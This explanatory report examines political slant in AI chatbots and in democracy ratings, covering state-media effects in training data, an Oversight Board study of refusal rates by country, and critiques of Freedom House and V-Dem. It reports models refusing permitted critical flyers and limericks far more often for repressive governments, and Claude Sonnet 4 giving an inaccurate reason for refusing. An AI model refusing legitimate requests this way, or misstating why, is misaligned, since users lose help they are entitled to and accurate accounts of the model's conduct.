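Training on each of the three collections made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news articles had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy.

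The comparison helps to separate the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese writing in general. Ordinary web pages also had some effect, so the milder treatment of China in Chinese may come partly from what Chinese people write. Censorship affects that writing too, so public opinion and state influence probably cannot be cleanly separated.

The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. It was weaker in English, which matches the gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models.

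The size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to its size in commercial models. Llama 2's earlier training data contained very little Chinese, and the new articles came near the end of its training, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the procedure resembles commercial training.

They also tested models on real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

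The researchers name two main limits. Their collections of state-coordinated news capture only part of the state's influence on the media, and nobody can observe how a commercial model would answer if it had never seen such text. They argue that state influence on training data best explains their results taken together, although each result alone could have other explanations. The case is strongest for China, where they could trace text from government scripts to training data to answers. For the other countries, they have only the final correlation.

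The researchers' main tests of commercial models date from 2023 to early 2025, but they say they have since replicated the phrase-completion, Chinese-English and 37-country results with the newest models available at publication. A company could remove the difference between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. State media could still influence the answers, but this kind of test would no longer detect it.

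### Does the developer's country matter too?

Chinese and Western models clearly differed on Xi. DeepSeek and Qwen both placed him in their top five in English and in Mandarin. None of the six Western models did so in English. Claude did in Mandarin, but based on only 17 of the 39 answers. Waight and colleagues found a similar contrast between DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's answers in Chinese. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions.

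The Western models' lists show no similar preference for their own countries' leaders. Donald Trump is not in any American model's top five, and Emmanuel Macron is not in the top five of Ministral, which has a French developer. A milder preference might not show up in these lists, such as the home bias that American models showed when scoring press freedom. American models may also treat the United States and its president differently, in which case a leader's score would be weak evidence of how they treat the country.

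Buyl and colleagues state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. But a developer's location affects a model in several ways at once, so DeepSeek's high score for Xi could come from Chinese text, from rules the company applies after training, or from both. The language of the question explains only part of the score, since DeepSeek also favoured Xi in English. In English, DeepSeek and Qwen preferred democratic leaders about as strongly as the Western models did, so a model's national origin does not determine how it rates autocrats in general.

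## Are chatbots equally willing to write criticism of every government?

Several leading models are less willing to write criticism of repressive governments than of free ones. The main evidence comes from the Oversight Board's study of ten models. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote every flyer the researchers requested against Donald Trump but refused most of those against Xi Jinping, even though Freedom House rates the United States as much freer than China.

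### How the Board tested the models

The Oversight Board used seven requests. Two were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two were for an argument that violence against the leader or institution was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

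Each of the ten places had four targets: a named leader, a high office such as the presidency, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The researchers made every request five times because a model can respond differently to the same words. Each model received 140 requests for each place, including 40 for critical material, for a total of 14,000 requests across all models and places. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

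The researchers accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the services' extra content filters. They also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which should discourage refusals. The results therefore describe the underlying models, and a consumer app with its own instructions and filters could behave differently.

The Board counted some responses as refusals even though the model never declined. These included flyers that praised the target or stayed neutral, limericks that made no negative reference to it, and answers to opinion questions that gave both sides roughly equal space and never reached a yes or no.

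Reviewers labelled 1,090 responses by hand, and the researchers used these to build an automatic classifier for each of the seven requests. The classifiers agreed with human judgements on 380 of another 390 responses. Of the ten errors, five were missed refusals and five were responses wrongly labelled as refusals, so misclassification is very unlikely to explain the main result.

### How Freedom House's ratings shaped the two groups

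The Board sorted places mainly by whether they enforce laws against criticising the authorities, rather than just having them, because such laws are common. It cites a UNESCO figure that defamation is still a crime in 160 countries.

Enforcement is harder to observe, so the researchers used Freedom House's ratings as a proxy. They looked at four questions on free expression in *Freedom in the World* and three in *Freedom on the Net*, which rates internet freedom. All five restrictive countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) are rated Not Free in both. Freedom House rates the five permissive places (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) as Free.

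The sample has no free country that actively enforces laws restricting speech and no unfree country without them. This makes the contrast between the groups clear, but the groups also differ in much more than these laws. The results therefore can't show whether models respond to the laws themselves or to a government's wider reputation for repression.

The choice of countries also limits how well the study can test the usual complaint, since the sample includes China but not Russia or Iran. The researchers picked restrictive countries that feature prominently in debates about content moderation, so the 34% refusal rate for this group isn't an estimate for unfree countries in general.

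### Which models refuse?

The average refusal rates for critical material, 14% for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive one, conceal large differences between models. The Board gives these rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
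| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" as shorthand for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "Claude Opus 4" for Claude Opus 4.1, according to its list of models.

Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini are missing from the table, but the overall averages of 14% and 34% imply that together they refused a little over 40% of requests about the permissive group and about two-thirds of those about the restrictive one. The two models often refused to criticise governments in either group, but did so more often when the government was repressive.

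The Board also estimated the difference with a statistical model that allows for variation between AI models, places and targets. This method compares the odds of refusal, which are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of compliance. A refusal rate of 14% means odds of 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.16, and a rate of 34% means odds of 0.52, about three times as high. In the statistical model, the estimated ratio was 8.6. This is higher because the statistical model compares each AI model's treatment of the two groups, whereas the overall averages combine AI models that refuse often with ones that never do.

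The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, mainly because there are only ten places. The ratio also varies by model. Based on the rates in the table, it is almost exactly 1 for GPT-5.2, about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and over 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Ranking the places by refusal rate gives a rougher check. Four of the five restrictive countries have the highest rates. Taiwan, which is permissive, ranks fifth, followed by the remaining restrictive country and then the other four permissive places. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten places into two groups of five would put the restrictive group this high or higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the researchers did not choose the places at random.

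Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding about requests that would help people organise. In the Board's study, Claude Opus 4 gave possible use in protests as a reason for refusing to write a flyer, and GPT-5 mini objected to writing persuasive political messages about both free and unfree governments.

### The Taiwan exception

Taiwan has the highest Freedom House score in the earlier table, but models were more likely to refuse to criticise its authorities than those of one restrictive country. In the Board's figures, the average refusal rate across the ten models was 23.5% for Taiwan and about 11% for the other four permissive places.

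Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast refused none of either.

The Board's figures for the remaining models appear to have the wrong labels. Its breakdown lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of requests about Taiwan, but according to the text, this model refused no critical material. The row fits DeepSeek-V3's overall rate, and the other Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT rows also match the text if their labels are rearranged. Relabeling the rows doesn't change Taiwan's average. If the correction is right, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan and about 3% of those about the other permissive places.

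Local speech laws can't explain these refusals, since the Board found that Taiwan either has no such laws or hardly enforces them. Perhaps the models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and all five against Xi, so it wasn't simply taking one side. The Board doesn't explain the exception.

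### Do refusals follow alliances?

Every permissive place is either the United States or one of its partners, so the two group averages can't separate the effect of alliances from the effect of restrictive laws. They do rule out simple favouritism, because if models generally protected the United States and its partners from criticism, refusal rates should be higher for the permissive group, and they are lower.

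Comparisons within the restrictive group are more informative. Turkey and Thailand are formal American allies and Saudi Arabia is a close partner, while China is a rival and Cambodia is closer to Beijing than to Washington. For three models, the Board reports how often they refused a protest flyer against named leaders:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
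| Xi Jinping, China | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | not reported | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
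| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan and four of five against bin Salman, but none against Xi or the Thai king. Neither a bias towards American partners nor a bias against them fits all four results. The first would not explain why the model criticised bin Salman more often than Xi, and the second would not explain why it refused every flyer against the king of Thailand, an American ally.

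Freedom House gives China and Saudi Arabia the same score, which makes them a matched pair. Llama refused more flyers against Xi than against bin Salman, Gemini 3 Pro refused one fewer against Xi, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer against either leader. Together, the three models refused 13 of 15 flyers against Xi and 10 of 15 against bin Salman, so on these counts they were no more willing to attack the leader of an American rival than the leader of an American partner.

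These samples are very small, with only five flyers requested per leader. A model that refused 40% of the time would write all five about 1 time in 13. If Llama had been equally likely to refuse flyers about Xi and bin Salman, and had refused six of the ten, the refusals would split five to one about 1 time in 21. With so many pairs of leaders to compare, chance alone should produce a few such splits. The five attempts also used the same wording, so a slightly different request might have changed the result.

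Even with larger samples, the comparison would include only one clear adversary of the United States, China. By chance alone, China would have the highest refusal rate of the five restrictive countries 1 time in 5. Adding Russia and Iran would help, as would adding more American partners with low ratings, such as Egypt and Bahrain.

The type of ruler may matter as well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama refused nearly every request for a flyer against the Thai and Cambodian kings and none against Erdogan, an elected president. But monarchy alone isn't enough to trigger a refusal, since both models wrote every flyer against King Charles. A law against criticizing leaders isn't enough either, since Turkey also punishes such criticism.

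### What the same models think of these governments

When the Board asked for opinions, the legal setting made no significant difference to how often models refused. Most of the variation was between models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined to take a position, although Gemini 3 Flash was willing to write any flyer. Llama, Grok and both DeepSeek models nearly always gave an opinion, but for several leaders Llama was reluctant to write the flyer.

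The models' opinions depended on the question. According to the Board's statistical model, the odds of a response recommending support for a restrictive government or leader were about one-eighth of the odds for a permissive one, but the odds of a response stating that there was no good reason to protest were 5.5 times as high. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the government or leader had done a good job. All three estimates are imprecise; the interval for protest, for example, runs from 1.3 to 22.7.

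These results look contradictory partly because different models produced them. Llama and Grok accounted for most of the difference on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models for most of the difference on protest. Only Llama contributed substantially to both. Models that often declined to answer, such as the Claude models, had less influence on the results.

The protest question is also a poor measure of stance. The Board counted "no, there are no good reasons to protest" as favourable to the government, even if the model's reason was that the police might arrest the user. Of the 232 "no" answers about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned "risk", though some of these also praised the government, and the other 99 did not mention it. Up to 40 of the 232 were answers about China from the two DeepSeek models, which rejected protest against every Chinese target every time.

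The answers also provide some evidence that two American models, GPT-5 mini and Grok, were not lenient towards American partners with poor ratings. The Board calculated the rate of favourable answers by model and place, combining all three opinion questions. GPT-5 mini gave no favourable answers about Saudi Arabia (35 answers) or Turkey (31 answers). Grok gave none about Turkey or Thailand, and its rate for China was 2%.

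Grok was almost as negative about some free countries, with favourable rates of 2% for Chile and 3% for the United States. The Board suggests that a model might answer this way by default, for example because it says yes if there is any good reason to protest. Taiwan was again an exception, with favourable rates of 49% from Grok and 56% from GPT-5 mini.

DeepSeek's models differed more sharply between governments. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable in all 60 of its answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its 56 answers. Both were also favourable to Cambodia in more than 60% of cases. But DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to Turkey in only 2% of cases, so it wasn't lenient towards restrictive governments in general. The Board warns that the samples for individual pairs of model and government are small.

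Refusal rates were much more uniform for requests involving violence. Models refused 94% of these requests about permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones. Most developers seem to have given their models a firm rule against such requests, which the models apply to nearly everyone. Only Grok showed a meaningful difference between the groups, refusing 61% of these requests about permissive places and 89% of those about restrictive ones.

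### Why are the refusals uneven?

The refusals may serve to protect users, as much of the models' advice against protesting plausibly does. That would explain why the models refuse to write flyers more often than limericks.

The Oversight Board puts less weight on this explanation because its requests came from Australia, where criticising foreign leaders is legal. It argues that models might refuse to help demonstrators in Brisbane protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. But the wording of the requests didn't indicate that the user was in Australia. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so it could reasonably be read as a request for a flyer to distribute there. DeepSeek-V3 evidently interpreted the Saudi request this way, since it declined to promote "protests within the country".

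The Brisbane example is therefore an extrapolation. A direct test would be to make each request twice, once for a protest in Bangkok and once for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If the models refused only the Bangkok flyer, concern for the user would be a good explanation. If they refused both, they would be applying Thai restrictions to people Thai law doesn't endanger. The limerick requests come closer to this test because they mention no protest.

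User safety also can't fully explain the differences in what chatbots will write. Turkey actively enforces its laws against criticism, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused flyers against Lai, whose critics in Taiwan face no comparable danger.

Legal caution could explain many of the same results, because the laws that make criticism dangerous also make it illegal. Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch, in almost all of its responses about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. The Board notes that many developers, including all six in the study, tell users not to break local laws. A model could have learned to apply that rule too broadly. But the reasons a model gives can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that it didn't write such material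 about any political leader, but it did write it about Trump.

A company-wide legal policy should affect all of a company's models, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about the restrictive group, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The difference more likely comes from how Google trained or tuned each model.

A third explanation is the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, presents the Board's results alongside Waight and colleagues' evidence that state media influences models. State media might explain favourable opinions, but it explains these refusals less well. The Board asked its questions in English, and Waight and colleagues found that answers were usually less favourable to China in English than in Chinese. Llama also had plenty of critical information about China, and its reasoning mentioned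 censorship and abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet when it advised against supporting the Communist Party.

Training data could still contribute in another way, though nobody has tested this. News and human-rights reports often describe people going to prison for criticising Xi or the Thai king, and a model might learn from them that requests for such criticism are dangerous. Accurate reporting about repression would then make the model less willing to help people criticise it.

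The Board concludes that it can't determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations from training data could explain some of the differences, while later tuning probably explains the more consistent behaviour. Nicolas Suzor, the law professor and Board member who led the study, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that much of the effect could come from inadequate checks by developers rather than deliberate censorship.

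For most of the models, the most plausible explanation seems to be that developers trained them to be cautious about dangerous requests and never compared the results across countries. A developer that wanted to protect foreign governments would be unlikely to produce a model that refuses to write flyers against Xi but advises users not to support him. DeepSeek's models are a harder case, because Chinese law restricts what the company's products can output about China.

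### What the companies replied

The companies have not explained the differences in detail. On the day of publication, AP reported in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* that it had emailed several of them and received no immediate replies. When Osmonbekov asked for comment, Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it works carefully to make Claude's answers balanced and that its latest models are much less prone to unnecessary refusals, according to *中國式審查正滲入美國AI模型 相關公司改善意願低*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. OpenAI pointed the newspaper to its published policy. *Do amerických AI modelů proniká čínská cenzura*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, also reports that under this policy, models should take an objective view by default and never avoid a topic merely because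 it is sensitive or controversial. Meta again declined to comment, and Google did not respond.

Neither reply addresses the gap between governments. Anthropic could reduce refusals overall without making them more even. If Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rates halved, from 59% to about 30% for the restrictive group and from 16% to 8% for the other, the model would still refuse nearly four times as often for the restrictive group. OpenAI's policy is about discussing topics, but a model can discuss the Saudi monarchy openly and still refuse to write a flyer against it. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests, at almost the same rate for both groups.

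Suzor told the Wall Street Journal that the results came mainly from a safety feature intended to protect users in countries such as China and Thailand, and from AI companies paying too little attention to inconsistent treatment. The Board's own report explains the results less firmly. Suzor has met employees of several leading American AI companies since the study came out, but 聯合新聞網 reports that he doubts the companies will change.

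The Board gets its funding from an irrevocable trust that Meta set up. It says that it analysed Meta's model, Llama, in the same way as the others and that Meta had no role in the research. The results show little sign of favouritism, since Llama had one of the widest gaps between the two groups.

### Do newer models behave differently?

Developers have since released newer models, so the study may no longer describe what most users see. Osmonbekov notes, for example, that Llama 4 Maverick differs from Muse Spark, Meta's newer proprietary system. No one appears to have published a retest of the Board's requests on the newer models, so Anthropic's claim of improvement has not been independently checked on this point.

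The closest evidence is *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to Waight and colleagues' study that compares models' answers to political questions in Chinese and English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one of the two languages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so models still refuse some political requests. Because these prompts ask for information and judgements rather than flyers or poems, the figures can't be compared with the Board's. They also don't show whether newer models still refuse more often when the government is repressive.

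## Do the ratings favour Western states and US allies?

Freedom House probably rated American allies too generously during the Cold War. The evidence for later years is less consistent, and little of it concerns V-Dem or the press freedom index. Many critics make a broader complaint about who pays for the ratings, who decides the scores and whose idea of freedom the scores reflect.

A careful critic would point to Freedom House's ties to the US government, which has long supplied most of its income. Former American officials have often led the organisation. It judges other countries by a liberal model of democracy that the US government promotes abroad, and the government uses the scores to help decide which countries get aid. The critic would argue that such a system can favour US allies even if nobody lies, because people who share an outlook can honestly make the same mistakes.

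### Who pays

*Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude* (Royce, 2026) reports that the US government provided 38% of Freedom House's income in 1991–92, about 82% in 2005–06 and 92% in 2020–21. Royce, who works at HSE University in Moscow, took the later figures from Freedom House's financial statements and made rough estimates of the earlier ones from a published chart. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article *Freedom House* gives 66% for 2006 but agrees with Royce on 86% for 2016.

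The US government also uses Freedom House's ratings. The political scientist Sarah Bush explains in *Should we trust democracy ratings?* (2017), a Washington Post article, that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency, uses them to help decide which countries qualify for its aid. The agency had given out more than $10 billion since 2004.

The income figures cover all of Freedom House's work, including its support for activists abroad. Its *FIW 2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) lists six private donors to that year's *Freedom in the World* ratings, including the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Lilly Endowment, and no government agency. This makes it less likely that officials directly paid for favourable scores. But Freedom House still has a reason not to offend, in any of its work, the government that provides nine-tenths of its income.

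That dependence on US government funding has probably shrunk. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and organisations that promote democracy lost much of their government funding. If the money had been inflating the scores of the United States and its partners, those scores should now start to fall. *Freedom in the World 2026*, the first edition that Freedom House scored after the cuts, lowered the American score. But one edition is too little evidence to settle the question, and Freedom House attributes the drop to events in the United States.

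V-Dem and Reporters Without Borders rely much less on US government money. V-Dem's funding has come mainly from Swedish and other European research funders, foundations and foreign ministries. Reporters Without Borders has had support from the European Union, the French and Swedish development agencies and private foundations, and it also sells albums of photographs. This funding gives the two publishers less reason to please the US government in particular, though a critic could reply that it is still Western money.

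### Who decides the scores

Bush's article *The Politics of Rating Freedom* (2017) argues that ideological affinity helped a private organisation's ratings gain so much authority in the United States. In her account, American journalists, officials and scholars trusted the ratings because the raters were experts, but also because they shared the raters' ideas about freedom.

The careers of Freedom House's leaders fit this account. Royce reports that Bush found biographical details for six of its executive directors, all of whom had worked for the US government or military. Raymond Gastil, who developed the ratings and ran them from 1972 to 1989, had done so too. Royce examined 39 senior figures from 2000 and found that 62% held a post in the government or a major American party at some point in their lives. Royce counts another 23% as close to those circles on looser grounds, such as marriage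 to an ambassador.

Some of the people in charge of the scores have also run Freedom House, which uses the scores in its campaigns. Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, notes that Gastil's first successor as survey coordinator was also Freedom House's executive director, and that the next coordinator became its president.

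Freedom House replies that its analysts are more international than its leaders. Gorokhovskaia, a research director at Freedom House, says in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024) that 72% of the analysts were outside the United States in 2022. But where analysts live is a poor guide to their politics, and Freedom House's own staff make the final decision on every score.

Her account of the rules for changing a score is a better defence. An analyst has to point to particular events or the final stage of a gradual change. A proposed law or a politician's stated intention isn't enough, and there must be evidence that the change has had an effect. Since the 2018 edition, each country report has explained any changes to its scores.

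These rules make it harder to mark a country down on a vague impression, but they could also have preserved part of any favouritism from the 1980s.

V-Dem relies more on people with inside knowledge of a country, but experts' nationality may also affect their ratings. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, Bush and Platas (2025) compared national and non-national experts, using V-Dem's data and their own survey about Uganda. In most cases the nationals gave more positive ratings. The researchers found some support for three explanations: the two groups use different information, they have different ideas of democracy, and people favour their own group.

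The result means that a country's score can depend on who fills in the questionnaire, but it does not show which group is right. Foreigners may rely too much on critical news reports, and nationals may be too loyal. If V-Dem uses a smaller share of nationals to rate states where answering such questions is dangerous, those states' scores could be somewhat lower than with a typical mix of experts.

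### Whose idea of freedom

Gorokhovskaia says that Freedom House bases its method on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The organisation defines democracy as fair, contested elections combined with courts, media and civil society that can check elected officials. A government that abolished poverty but banned the opposition would get little credit for abolishing poverty.

The Italian political scientist Diego Giannone argued in 2010 that the questions behind Freedom House's ratings also reflect neoliberal economic ideas, for example by treating private property and free enterprise as parts of freedom. Bush makes a related argument in her Washington Post article, that such ratings define democracy for their audiences as well as measuring it.

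This objection is strongest when people use the ratings as a general verdict on a government. A rating of political freedom can be accurate without covering hospitals, but it does not measure how well a government serves its people.

Freedom House also defines its concept loosely. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues repeat an older complaint that the organisation never clearly specified what it was measuring, included overlapping indicators and added them up without justifying the method. Most of these researchers work on V-Dem, a rival project, but a vague concept does leave more room for analysts' sympathies to affect the ratings.

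### What rated governments and other critics say

China rejects the ratings on principle. In a 2021 white paper on democracy, its government argued that a country's own people, not a handful of outsiders, should judge whether it is democratic. That standard would rule out every international rating, however accurate. It also assumes that people can judge freely, which is one of the things the ratings are meant to measure. China's foreign ministry had announced sanctions against Freedom House and four other organisations in December 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong.

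Russia designated Freedom House an "undesirable" organisation in May 2024, but Russian scholars have been less dismissive. Royce looked at 30 articles from 2020 to 2024 in Russian academic journals that discussed Freedom House's judgement of at least one country. Six were critical or sceptical, three were neutral, and 21 used the ratings without questioning them.

In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, made a more specific objection in a working paper on why India does poorly in perception-based indices. They examined *Freedom in the World*, V-Dem and an Economist Intelligence Unit index. They complained that these depend on the opinions of small groups of unidentified experts, and found it implausible that India's ratings had fallen to levels last seen during the Emergency of the 1970s, when the government suspended civil liberties.

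The publishers can partly answer the charge of bias by disclosing how they produce their ratings. Freedom House's 2017 acknowledgements name its analysts and describe their jobs. One worked at the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, so the disclosure also helps critics. V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous, but Knutsen and colleagues point out that it publishes every expert's scores and the method for combining them. An Indian researcher could therefore check whether one or two harsh experts account for India's low rating.

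India is an American partner, so its complaint is hard to explain by a simple bias towards American partners. Some complaints from the right are also hard to explain that way. The Heritage Foundation's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018) accuses the organisation of bias against mainstream conservative parties in five countries. One example is Freedom House's criticism of a bill that would have made landlords check their tenants' immigration status.

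Royce makes a similar accusation against V-Dem. V-Dem's score for Slovakia fell from 73 to 58 (out of 100) after Robert Fico returned to power, while Poland's rose from 45 to 62 after voters removed the national conservatives. Both countries are US allies, so if V-Dem's experts treated the two governments unfairly, they did so because of ideology rather than alliance with the US.

A slant towards US allies is easy to confuse with a liberal slant. Royce attributes Israel's V-Dem score of 62 to alliance and Hungary's score of 32 to liberal hostility, although Hungary is also a formal American ally. Someone who explains one ally's high score by alliance and another's low score by ideology will find support in almost any set of ratings. A researcher who wants to test either explanation has to say beforehand which countries it applies to.

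### The ratings of the United States

In their latest editions, both publishers lowered their ratings of the United States for 2025, V-Dem very sharply. They would be unlikely to do this if they simply served the US government.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts loyal to the older foreign-policy establishment might well have marked the United States down under Donald Trump. He is at odds with much of that establishment, and Royce describes him as hostile to Freedom House and similar organisations.

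Ratings from the Biden years are more informative, because that administration explicitly aimed to promote democracy. Freedom House wrote at the time that the administration had struggled to advance democratic reform at home. American scores for government transparency and freedom of assembly improved, but political violence, threats and a decline in academic freedom cancelled out the gains.

V-Dem has also lowered the scores of American allies. *U.S. Allies Drive Much of World's Democratic Decline, Data Shows*, a press analysis of V-Dem's liberal democracy scores, reports that 19 allies became more democratic in the 1990s, while only six became very slightly less so. In the 2010s, allies accounted for much of the worldwide decline. But a score can fall a long way and still be too high, so researchers need something to compare allies' scores with to find out whether they are too high.

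### Do allies score higher than other indices suggest?

Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with several other indices of democracy and tested whether the differences were related to a country's ties to the United States, using measures such as votes in the UN General Assembly, alliances, American aid and military conflict. Most reasons for indices to differ should have nothing to do with these ties, so if Freedom House is more generous than the others mainly towards countries friendly to the United States, that suggests a political slant.

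Steiner found strong and consistent evidence of a substantial slant towards countries with closer ties to the United States up to the late 1980s. For the later period, his estimates were less consistent but in the same direction. An earlier manuscript, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), describes the later slant as smaller. Most of his data for the later period stop in 2000, and he warns against applying the result to recent ratings.

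Bush found a similar pattern for 1972 to 2004. According to Royce, countries that voted more like the United States at the UN had higher average ratings from Freedom House than from Polity, an American dataset on political systems.

If the slant did weaken after the 1980s, the cause is unclear. The Cold War was ending, so there was less reason to excuse friendly dictators as a defence against communism. But Gastil also left in 1989, and Steiner's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of his departure from that of the change in world politics.

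One of Steiner's measures also works badly for the Gulf, because it treats a country as close to the United States if the two have similar formal alliances. It placed Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the countries furthest from the United States in 2000, although some of them were strategic partners. Steiner noticed the problem but kept the measure, because dropping it after seeing the results would have let him choose the answer. The mistake could hide some favouritism towards the Gulf monarchies, which matter most for a comparison with Russia, Iran and China.

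### What a comparison of two indices can show

These tests can detect only a relative slant. Suppose T is a country's true freedom and A is 1 for an American ally and 0 for any other country. Two indices, F and P, each add some number of points to the scores of allies:

F = T + f × A

P = T + p × A

Subtracting one from the other removes T, which nobody can observe:

F − P = (f − p) × A

If F adds 10 points for allies and P adds 6, the test shows a slant of 4. It shows the same slant if F is fair and P takes 4 points away from allies, and no slant if both add 10. Steiner acknowledges that his study cannot address a Western bias that all the indices share through their common idea of liberal democracy.

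The result therefore depends on the benchmark. Royce prefers Polity, but concedes that it is American and has been part of a CIA-funded project since the late 1990s. If Polity favours American allies too, the comparison understates Freedom House's slant.

But Polity has also given the United States oddly low scores. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), point out that it lowered the country's score from 10 to 8 after Trump's election in 2016. That was below its score during racial segregation or before women could vote. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Somalia's and Haiti's. Polity therefore does not obviously favour the United States.

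### The largest estimate, and how far to trust it

Royce estimates the size of the slant, which Steiner and Bush did not do directly. The data cover 2,864 combinations of country and year from 1972 to 2018. Royce averaged Freedom House's seven-point grades for political rights and civil liberties, then converted each average to a scale from 0 to 100. This score differs from the 100-point total that Freedom House publishes today.

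The measure of democracy, D, uses two of Polity's components. One is how competitively a country selects its chief executive. The other, which counts double, is how freely people can pursue alternative policies and leaders. The measure of closeness to the United States, U, averages a country's UN voting record and the share of its imported weapons that came from American-aligned suppliers. Both also run from 0 to 100. The fitted equation is

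Freedom House score = −4.8 + 0.65 × D + 0.40 × U

If two countries have the same Polity score, but one scores 80 for closeness to the United States and the other scores 20, the equation predicts that Freedom House will score the first 0.40 × 60 = 24 points higher. That is almost one and a half grades on the old seven-point scale, enough to move a country from Not Free to Partly Free.

The gap is widest for countries in the middle of the Polity scale. In four middle categories, countries close to the United States averaged 21 to 33 points more than distant ones. Outside those categories, the gap was as small as 7 points.

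The direction of this result agrees with Steiner and Bush, but its size is doubtful because the equation counts any difference in freedom that Polity misses as an effect of alliance. Royce's Polity measure correlates at 0.88 with the average Freedom House rating, which leaves about 22% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Some of that variation must be error in one index or the other, some could be political slant, and some could be real differences in civil liberties, since Polity was never meant to be an index of freedom.

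Random error matters here for the same reason as in a test of chatbots. Suppose that countries close to Washington are on average 50 points freer than distant ones, and that Polity's reliability within each group is 0.8. Error alone would then create a false gap of (1 − 0.8) × 50 = 10 points between countries with equal Polity scores. A gap of 28 points, which Royce finds in one of the middle categories, would require a reliability as low as 0.44. Error could therefore explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it.

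Royce argues that the true slant is larger than the estimate, since random error in the measure of closeness would make its effect look too small. Royce is right about that error, but error in the measure of democracy biases the estimate upward, and Polity measures democracy coarsely, with only a few categories for each component.

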